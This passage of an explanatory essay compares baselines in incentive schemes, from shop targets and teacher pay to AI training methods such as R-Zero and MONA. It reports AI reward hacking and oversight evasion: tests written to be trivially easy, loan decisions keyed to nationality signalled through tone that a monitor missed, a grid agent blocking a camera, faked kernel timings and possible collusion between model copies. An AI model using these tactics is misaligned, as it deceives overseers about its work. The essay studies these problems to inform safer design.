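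Luo and colleagues' results show that the choice of reference can greatly change a score without any exploit. One of their kernels was 93 times as fast as a plain PyTorch program but about twice as fast as FlashInfer, a library that specialists had already optimised. In the official evaluation for a kernel-writing contest, the kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer, ahead of the top score in its category.

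## When the expectation comes from peers or opponents

Head office can avoid the ratchet effect by comparing a shop with other shops instead of with its own past, because a good year then no longer raises the manager's target. The comparison also helps to separate a manager's effort from luck that affected every shop.

Suppose each manager's result is

result = effort + shared luck + own luck

and the score is that result minus the average of the other managers' results. A recession that costs every shop 10 sales lowers both numbers by 10, so it drops out. Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that competition between workers is useful only as a way to extract this kind of information, and that competition in itself is "worthless".

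Subtracting peers' results from a shop's result removes the luck they share but adds the peers' own luck. If shared luck has a variance of 36 and each shop's own luck has a variance of 16, a raw result has a variance of 52. Subtracting one peer's result lowers the variance to 32, and subtracting the average of eight peers' results lowers it to 18. But if shared luck has a variance of only 4, the raw variance is 20, and subtracting one peer's result raises it to 32.

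In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström warned that filtering luck out of pay can go too far. For example, removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions. He also warned that comparing people who work together can make them cooperate less or collude.

### Holding back together and harming rivals

Both dangers arise because each manager's score subtracts the average of the other managers' sales. Among n managers, an extra sale raises one manager's score by 1 and lowers each of the others' by 1/(n − 1), so the total stays the same. If all the managers ease off equally, their scores don't change and they all do less work. But each of them could gain a point per extra sale by breaking the arrangement, so it is unlikely to last unless they can notice and punish whoever breaks it.

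When n shops are compared, a manager who makes one rival lose a sale gains 1/(n − 1) of a point. With two shops, that is as much as the manager would gain by making a sale. With three, it is half as much, and with 118, the number of English hospital trusts in the mortality comparison, it is less than a hundredth as much.

Lazear (1989) argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that firms that reward people relative to each other should narrow pay gaps to reduce uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. Halving the prize for beating a colleague halves the gain from undermining that colleague, but it also halves the gain from working harder, so the firm must accept some loss of effort.

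### Fruit pickers who could see one another

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) found that pickers on a British fruit farm jointly limited their effort when their pay depended on how much they picked relative to co-workers in the same field that day. Partway through the season, the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilo. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under the fixed rate.

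Suppose 50 people pick 10 kg an hour each, and the farm sets the rate per kg so that the average picker earns £5 an hour. If one of them speeds up to 15 kg, that person earns £7.43 and the other 49 lose about 5p each. The fast picker's extra £2.43 comes out of the others' pay. If everyone speeds up to 15 kg, they all still earn £5.

The pickers held back more when they worked alongside friends, but only where they could watch one another. They did not hold back on one of the farm's fruits, which grew on tall, dense shrubs that hid them from each other. If they had been holding back out of kindness, they should have done so there too. Bandiera and colleagues' results fit better with an understanding that the pickers enforced, or with fear of how the others would react. The comparison between fruits also makes it less likely that better weather or growing experience explains the whole improvement,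 although the evidence comes from a single farm.

### Paying teachers by rank

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes a peer comparison for teachers that avoids several kinds of gaming. The education authority groups each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in similar classrooms. After a test at the end of the year, the authority ranks each pupil within the group. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of her pupils' percentiles.

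A pupil at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of the group, so the teacher has in effect won 70% of a long series of one-against-one contests. To set the prize for a contest, let R be the value to society of one more unit of teaching for a pupil, and let h(0) be the amount by which that unit raises the chance of winning when two teachers work equally hard. With a prize of R/h(0), the teacher's expected gain from the extra unit is

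h(0) × R/h(0) = R

For example, if an extra hour is worth $2 and raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%, the prize should be $400. If the teacher competes against 100 others, each contest should pay $4.

The argument holds only if luck plays a large enough part. If luck hardly mattered, a slight advantage would almost guarantee a win, and the formula would set a very small prize. A teacher might then do better to give up than to match a hard-working rival's effort.

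Using only ranks also makes coaching harder. To measure progress on a common scale, testing agencies have to repeat some questions or formats from year to year, and teachers can drill pupils on them. Ranking doesn't need a common scale, so every test can be completely new.

Paying by rank also removes one way for teachers to collectively reduce their effort. If their pay depended on how many points their pupils were ahead of the average, they could lobby the testing agency to squeeze the reported scores closer together. Their expected pay would stay the same but depend less on their effort. This wouldn't work with pay by rank, because squeezing the scores doesn't change anyone's rank.

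There is also no target to negotiate, and the total bonus pot is fixed. Barlevy and Neal contrast this with an English scheme that required teachers to document that their pupils had progressed at least as well as their peers. The scheme had no objective way to make that comparison, and the large number of teachers who received the bonus raised doubts about how strict the officials had been.

Small contests would bring collusion back. If two teachers knew from the start that they were competing, they could agree to put in less effort. If the authority chose the pairs after the test, teachers could lobby for a weak opponent. Barlevy and Neal therefore favour large, anonymous contests, where they expect less collusion, although they don't test this. They also advise against contests between teachers in the same school, who need to help each other.

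Their scheme doesn't address outright cheating or skills the test leaves out, such as creativity. Teachers who privately know how talented they are may also put in too little effort, though a larger bonus could partly correct this. Because their model covers only one year, it leaves out a school's incentive to make new pupils start badly. Ranking pupils against others with the same starting score doesn't remove that incentive.

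Field trials have given mixed results. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016), in *Pay by Design*, assigned teachers in 216 schools in western China to bonuses based on percentiles, on their class's average score or on its average gain over the year. The percentile bonuses worked best and benefited pupils throughout the class.

In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper compared pay for percentile with a simpler bonus for getting pupils to reach set levels of proficiency, and the simpler bonus did at least as well. In rural Uganda, Gilligan and colleagues found that pay for percentile didn't raise overall maths scores but did keep more pupils in school, with attendance a year later at 60%, compared with 56% without the bonuses. In schools that had textbooks, pupils also did better on the questions that the books covered.

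The results may differ because teachers can see what a proficiency level requires, while a percentile depends on rivals they never meet. The Ugandan results also suggest that a well-designed bonus achieves little if teachers lack the materials to respond to it. Test scores can't show whether anonymity prevented collusion, so the claim that it does still rests on theory.

### Setting tasks by comparing two learners

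In reinforcement learning, one program can set the tasks that another has to solve. If the setter earns reward whenever the solver fails, it can simply produce impossible tasks. In 2020, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed a method called PAIRED that uses a second solver to prevent this. The setter designs mazes, for instance, and both solvers attempt them. The setter's reward is

regret = second solver's reward − first solver's reward

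The setter and the second solver both try to make this number large, while the first solver tries to make it small. Regret is again the shortfall from the best achievable result, and here the second solver's result stands in for the best.

| Maze | Second solver succeeds | First solver succeeds | Setter's reward for failure alone | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
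| Hard but possible | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| No way out | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Neither solver gains by failing on purpose, because the second is rewarded for widening the gap between their scores and the first for narrowing it. But if the two become equally good, regret is zero even on mazes that a better solver could finish, so the setter gets no reward for proposing them.

### Questions that split the solver's answers

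Newer systems apply the idea of a task setter to language models. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a setter that writes maths questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. There is no answer key. The solver's most common answer serves as the correct one, and the setter's reward, before a deduction for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

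where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The setter earns 1 if five answers match, 0.4 if eight match and nothing if all ten do.

The weakness is that p measures how often the solver agrees with itself, not how often it is right. Suppose the setter asks, "A shop sells pens in packs of six for £3. How much do eight pens cost?" The answer is £4 if the price is 50p a pen and £6 if the customer has to buy two packs. A solver that gives each answer half the time earns the setter the maximum reward, although the question is merely unclear. Whichever answer the solver happens to give more often then becomes the training label.

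Huang and colleagues recognise that low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question. They train the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match. This filter removes questions whose answers vary widely, but it would keep the one about the pens. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning tests and from 49.07 to 47.35 on maths. These losses may come partly from questions of the wrong difficulty, which the filter also removes.

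The labels got worse as training went on. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that, judged against a stronger model, 79% of the self-made labels were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. This decline doesn't show that the setter was exploiting ambiguity, because the questions were also getting harder, and a majority vote would be wrong more often on harder questions even if every question were unambiguous.

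Performance eventually fell too. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for three. Bad labels may have contributed to the decline, but it's unclear from the timing alone how much.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the labelling problem by using programming tasks. In one type, the model writes a short program and an input, then has to predict the output. Running the program in Python gives the correct answer, so the label doesn't depend on a vote. The setter earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Unlike R-Zero's reward, this one favours tasks that the solver rarely gets right. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved half the time.

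R-Zero still worked over a few rounds despite its noisy labels, however. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, its maths average was 1 to 3.5 points higher than Absolute Zero's on all four models tested. R-Zero trained on maths questions and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison is a poor test of the labels alone.

A more recent method, Marvo, brings back something close to regret. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, train a model that answers questions about images and can run Python code to inspect them. Their setter writes both a question and its answer, and earns

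accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

The pens question would earn nothing, because running code doesn't show which meaning the shop intended. A question with a wrong answer key would usually earn little, since the solver would be marked wrong either way.

Yang and colleagues compared this with an R-Zero-style reward on two models over three rounds and seven benchmarks, which gives 42 changes from one round to the next.

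| | R-Zero-style reward | Marvo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes for the worse, of 42 | 9 | 5 |
| Largest fall, in points | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Final average, 7-billion-parameter model | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| Final average, 4-billion-parameter model | 51.4 | 52.0 |

The smaller drops suggest steadier training, but the final averages are close. Yang and colleagues also point out that training can stall if the solver always succeeds with tools and always fails without them. The setter then earns the maximum reward, so training doesn't push it to change its questions, and the solver has nothing left to learn from them.

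Other variations change who supplies the comparison. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the setter when several solvers disagree with each other. An unclear question could still earn that reward if the solvers read it differently. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the setter and solver so they can work on tasks with no automatic check, but this gives the setter another learned model whose mistakes it might exploit.

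### Would copies of one model hold back together?

If one model both sets and solves the tasks, it could in principle help itself by failing. In Absolute Zero, write s for the solver's success rate on a task. As long as s is neither 0 nor 1, the setter earns 1 − s and the solver earns s on average. If the two rewards have equal weight, the total is

(1 − s) + s = 1

By this measure, a model that solves a quarter of its own tasks does as well as one that solves three-quarters.

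Training doesn't use this total, though. Each response earns only the reward for its own role, so a wrong answer gets no credit for making the task look difficult. Zhao and colleagues also deduct half a point for a wrong answer, which makes solving more tasks worthwhile even in the combined total. After training, their coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. These gains rule out wholesale deliberate failure, although a slight loss of effort could go unnoticed.

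The same distinction applies when developers score several copies of a model against each other. The copies' scores add up to zero however well they all do, so if hard work also reduced their reward, they would earn more in total by all doing less. But an ordinary update, including GRPO's with its group mean, reinforces any single answer that beats the others. This works against an agreement to hold back, just as the extra £2.43 tempted each fruit picker to speed up.

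Learning programs can overcome that temptation if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. In a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), simple reinforcement learners set prices for competing firms. Like the fruit pickers, they could see what their rivals had done, in this case the previous round's prices, but they had no other way to communicate. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one firm undercut the others, they punished it and then gradually returned to high prices.

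Copies that answer a prompt separately can't see each other's work. Even so, a capable model that knew its rivals were copies of itself could expect them to reason as it did, and might hold back on the assumption that they would too. This is conjecture, and the pricing experiment isn't evidence for it, because those learners relied on seeing past prices, not on knowing that their rivals were similar to them.

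## Keeping the expectation out of the learner's reach

Upcoding, base-year gaming and collusion among peers all work by changing the baseline. They become pointless if the baseline stays the same whatever the scored party does. Write outcome(π) for the result of behaving in way π, and b for the baseline. Then for any two ways of behaving,

[outcome(π) − b] − [outcome(π′) − b] = outcome(π) − outcome(π′)

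so whatever raises the score also raises the outcome. The baseline may be inaccurate and may differ from case to case, but it must not depend on anything the scored party controls.

A party that picks its own cases also picks which baselines are subtracted from its score, so the total subtracted has to stay the same whichever cases it picks. The total-gain score that Wang, Bates and colleagues recommend for hospitals meets this requirement. Untreated patients would add zero to it, so the score equals the total outcome of all patients, treated or not, minus the total they could have expected without treatment. The hospital's choice of patients doesn't change the amount subtracted.

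### Payments that depend on other people's reports

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, applied the condition to a firm whose head office divides resources among its units but knows less about them than their managers do. Each manager keeps the unit's profit, and may gain by sending head office false information. Groves's solution is to pay each manager

own profit + expected profit of the other units − a fixed charge

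A manager's own profit and the others' profit add up to the profit of the whole firm, so the manager does best by reporting truthfully. The charge doesn't change this, for the same reason that a constant baseline doesn't. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives the more general rule that the charge may vary as long as it depends only on the others' reports. A common charge is the most that the others could have earned if this manager had not taken part.

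Suppose head office has a spare van, which would earn shop A £10,000, shop B £7,000 and shop C £4,000. Head office gives the van to the shop that claims the highest figure. If everyone is honest, A gets the van, and its score is the £10,000 it earns minus the £7,000 the others could have earned without it, which is £3,000. If B falsely claims £12,000, B gets the van and earns £7,000, but is charged the £10,000 that A would have earned. B's score is then −£3,000, compared with zero if it had told the truth.

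Now suppose head office subtracts each manager's own forecast. A would score zero with an honest forecast, but could claim £7,100, still get the van and score £2,900. Every manager would have a reason to forecast low, as with any target people set for themselves.

The independence holds for each manager acting alone, but not for two acting together. If B agrees to claim only £4,000, A's charge drops by £3,000, which the two can share. The charges may also fail to cover the costs. Suppose a shared warehouse costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to three shops. Each shop pays 100 minus the warehouse's combined value to the other two, so the shops pay 30, 20 and 10, and head office must cover the remaining 40. Nisan shows that such shortfalls cannot be avoided in general.

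### Rewards for a team of learners

Computer scientists use nearly the same formula to train many learning programs, or agents, towards a shared goal. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines an agent's difference reward as the team's result minus a term that depends only on the other agents' actions. One version subtracts the result the team would have had if the agent had taken a fixed default action.

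An example with three shops shows how a difference reward differs from a peer average. Shops A, B and C sell 10, 8 and 6 units. If A closed, four of its ten customers would go to the other two, and total sales would fall from 24 to 18. A's difference reward is therefore 6.

| What A's manager does | Sales of A, B and C | A's score against the peer average | A's difference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
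| Nothing unusual | 10, 8, 6 | +3 | 6 |
| Finds a new customer | 11, 8, 6 | +4 | 7 |
| Wins over one of B's customers | 11, 7, 6 | +4.5 | 6 |
| Drives one of B's customers away | 10, 7, 6 | +3.5 | 5 |

Under the peer average, taking B's customer raises A's reward more than finding a new one, and even driving the customer away raises it. The difference reward rises only when total sales do, but calculating it requires knowing what B and C would have sold without A. If head office adds the four returning customers to the others' actual sales, it gets 17 in the last row instead of 18, and A is not penalized.

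Rewarding each agent with the team's total would be safe, but with many agents, noise from the others obscures each one's contribution. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 agents a faulty measuring device and had it decide whether to include the device in a group whose errors should cancel out. Agents rewarded with the shared result had trouble learning. Agents did best when their reward was the shared result minus its average over their own possible choices. With 1,000 agents, this difference reward beat a simple search by a factor of up to 20.

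In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents had to spread their visits to a bar over a week. They eventually reached the best arrangement with either a shared reward or a difference reward. When every night counted equally, the shared reward took 6,500 simulated weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. As in the algebra of policy updates, the subtraction in the difference reward changed how fast the agents learned but not their goal.

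With teams of language models, researchers can run the alternatives instead of estimating them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Trace Is the State* with pairs in which one agent writes a plan and the other solves the problem. Their method returns to the moment before the plan, samples several other plans and lets the team finish the task with each one. Each plan's baseline is the mean reward of the other plans, so a plan can't raise or lower its own baseline. If four plans lead to average rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50, the best plan's baseline is 0.42 and its advantage is 0.33.

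The ranking from four runs per plan had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from 16 runs. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29. The guarantee holds only if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next. An agent that changed an outside database could alter the conditions for the other plans too, and rewinding the conversation would not undo that change.

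### Frozen, outside and simpler expectations

Most institutions and AI developers can't rerun the past, so they protect the baseline in easier ways. The simplest is to freeze it. The reference answer in PAR comes from a model that no longer changes, so the model in training can't lower the reference score. An outdated reference would do no harm if training used the plain difference between the two scores. But PAR's curve is almost flat for answers far ahead of the reference, so once most answers are that good, the model learns little from further improvement.

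A frozen reference weakens the incentive for both honest improvement and exploits, and updating it would restore both. In the earlier example, an honest answer scored 4 points above the reference and an exploit scored 10 above it, but their rewards differed by only 0.018. If the developers switch to a reference that scores 4 points higher, the leads shrink to 0 and 6, and the rewards differ by about 0.5. It would be safer to update the reference only after someone has checked that the newer model's higher scores reflect better answers.

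Another protection is to have a separate party estimate the expected performance. In Medicare's formula, a separate party estimates the coefficients, but the insurers supply the diagnoses. Pay for percentile goes further by using other teachers' pupils to set the baseline. But an outsider tends to know less than the party being scored, and Wang and colleagues' limit on regret rises with the size of the resulting errors.

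Designers can also drop the inputs that are easiest to inflate, as CMS did with some diagnoses in V28, but this makes the adjustment cruder. In the Hill and Vale example, the only input was whether a patient was high-risk. If these were the only hospitals in the country and officials removed that input to stop them from padding their records, expected deaths would be 37 at each. Hill's 24 deaths would be 13 fewer than expected, and Vale's 48 would be 11 more. The padding would stop, but Vale would look worse than Hill even though it is the better hospital.

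### A physical limit as the target

Computer code can be judged against a standard that nobody can shift, because it comes from the hardware. *SOL-ExecBench* compares a GPU kernel's running time with a calculated minimum called the speed of light. To calculate it, the benchmark divides the amount of arithmetic the task needs and the amount of data it has to move by the chip's maximum rate for each, then takes the longer of the two times.

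A program's speedup over ordinary software was almost uncorrelated (0.10) with how close it came to this limit. A program could run ten times as fast as its reference and still take more than ten times the minimum time.

The score nevertheless uses a software baseline as well:

score = (baseline time − limit) / [(kernel time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. The baseline still has to be right. If it were 150, the kernel that takes 75 would score 0.80, and if somebody had faked a baseline of 55, the same kernel would score 0.17.

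The designers keep these baselines secret and may replace them as better programs appear, so that the benchmark stays difficult. Scores from different releases aren't directly comparable. AI agents wrote the current baselines over several rounds, and each group could build on the valid programs from the previous round. Because agents keep finding new ways to fake a running time, a person reviews every program before it becomes a baseline, which takes time.

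The limit can also be wrong. The calculation uses the size of the data but not its content, so it misses legitimate shortcuts for repetitive data. The designers therefore treat any time below the limit as a reason to check both the program and the calculation. Unlike other baselines, the limit can catch some faked outcomes, but only physically impossible ones, so a kernel that takes 90 microseconds and fakes a time of 60 would pass.

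Few institutions have anything comparable. The lowest possible number of deaths in a hospital is zero, but knowing that doesn't help anyone estimate how many a good hospital would have with the same patients.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

An expectation model that keeps learning needs more protection than a fixed one, because the scored party's behaviour can affect what the model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while acting on it. Its theory applies equally well to an agent whose baseline is still being learned.

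In their example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. What the parents would say determines how far the child can manipulate the result:

- If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what was already true. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world settle the result and the agent can only discover them.
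- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, then the choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds. The process is unriggable, meaning that no behaviour changes the average result.
- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing the parent. The process is riggable.

A baseline b is unriggable if its average is the same for every policy. A shop can rig a target based on its sales last year, and an insurer can rig a payment based on the diagnoses it submits. A national average over 118 hospital trusts is nearly unriggable for any one trust, as long as that trust can't change how its own patients look in the records.

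If a score simply subtracts the baseline, it is enough for the baseline to be unriggable. The average score is the average outcome minus a constant, even if the agent can affect which baseline applies in which situation. An unriggable baseline is no longer enough once the score has a threshold. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a clinic gets easy patients, who will score 70, or hard ones, who will score 50. The correct baselines are 65 and 45, so the clinic beats its baseline by 5 either way. If it can swap the two baselines before the toss, it beats its baseline by 25 with the easy patients and falls short by 15 with the hard ones. The average baseline is still 55 and the average margin is still 5, but a bonus for beating the baseline by more than 10 now pays out half the time instead of never.

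Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in which a chess player can swap the rewards for winning and losing before knowing which colour it will play. The player makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. They also prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards, provided the set of possible worlds is rich enough. The chess example shows why this result is only limited reassurance.

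They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent that could rig its learning never asked either of them. It stayed undecided between the two careers and took the money, which gave it an apparent reward of 4.9. Judged by what the mother would have said, its reward was −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

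Their remedy is to use the answer the agent would have received under a default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but this has no effect on what the envelope would have contained. The Medicare equivalent would be to pay for the diagnoses that traditional Medicare would have recorded for the same person. Geruso and Layton measured upcoding against this standard, but they could estimate it only for whole counties and groups.

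Keeping the expectation out of the learner's reach leaves designers less room to correct it later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can correct while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable baseline have to decide nearly everything in advance, including what would count as asking a parent. Officials who revise a formula whenever they find an error give the people it scores a reason to influence the revisions.

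### Baselines for side effects

Some designers subtract a penalty when an agent, such as a robot or program, changes its surroundings more than its task requires. They need a baseline to compare the surroundings against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the agent could still reach other states of the world. A state that takes N steps to reach has reachability γ^N, so with γ = 0.9, a state ten steps away counts as 0.35 and one the agent can never reach counts as 0. The agent is penalized for making states harder to reach than they are in the baseline.

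Suppose a robot earns a point for lifting a parcel off a belt that ends in a crusher, while somebody eats lunch in the same room.

| Baseline | Unwanted incentive | How the robot could shift it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The starting state | Stop the person eating, because the lunch was whole at the start | Leave the room in a worse state before the next session begins |
| The state if the robot had done nothing since the start | Put the parcel back after earning the point, because without the robot the crusher would have destroyed it | Mislead the model that predicts what would have happened |
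| The state if the robot did nothing in this step | Cause damage that appears only later | Take an earlier action that makes the damage happen anyway |

The step-by-step baseline removes the reason to put the parcel back, because once the parcel is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe. But this baseline starts from the state that the robot's earlier actions produced. If the robot puts a glass on the belt, the glass will break a few steps later whether or not the robot does anything in those steps, so those steps carry no penalty. The comparison has to account for the later breakage at the step when the robot puts the glass down. The clinic that dropped its check-ups benefited from the same gap.

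The starting state is the hardest of the three to manipulate, but using it penalizes the robot for everything other people do. The prediction of what would have happened without the robot resembles Armstrong and colleagues' envelope. It is safe from manipulation only if the robot can't affect the data behind it.

### An overseer's forecast in place of later results

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it, and this is how an agent can learn to set up an exploit in one step and cash it in later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that credit. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each action with

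immediate reward + an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

and ignores what actually happens afterwards. PPO's critic also forecasts later rewards, but it learns from the rewards that arrive. If tampering reliably leads to a high reward, the critic's forecast rises for situations in which the agent has tampered. An overseer's forecast rises only if the overseer thinks the action is a good idea.

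Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on a proper set of hidden tests. MONA led to better code, with a lower measured reward. The two runs used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the earlier step of writing the tests.

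In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. It scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, and the monitor detected almost none of this. Under MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without that knowledge, and changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

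The third test was a grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the session. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored by pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent did not do this, but when the forecasts were poor, it sometimes failed the task and needed to look a few steps ahead to succeed.

These are small, artificial settings, and two of them have only two steps. For the programming task, the researchers had to tell Gemini to write bad code so that training had something to improve. In a variation on the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a frozen copy of the model reached when it finished each decision. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy read the summary and responded to its tone. Freezing a model keeps its parameters fixed, but a learner that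 writes the text the model reads can still influence its forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues rank a forecast as safest if it credits an action only when the action would help the overseer finish the task in their own way. This forecast also restricts the agent most, but they expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task. A prediction market might forecast more accurately, but its traders could notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The agent would then receive approval for hiding it.

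MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which top Go players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly catch and correct. It makes more sense where a reward is easy to exploit and an unnoticed exploit would do serious harm. In a game with clear rules, it would reduce performance without any benefit.

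### Faked outcomes

None of these protections stops a learner from tampering with the outcome. A program that tampers with its tests keeps its lead over an honest one even with the best baseline, and Groves's managers report truthfully only if the profit they keep is real.

MONA has the same weakness within a single step. In the programming task, a model could skip the elaborate plan and write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method does nothing to prevent this. An overseer has to notice it in the code or test the program on inputs the model has never seen.
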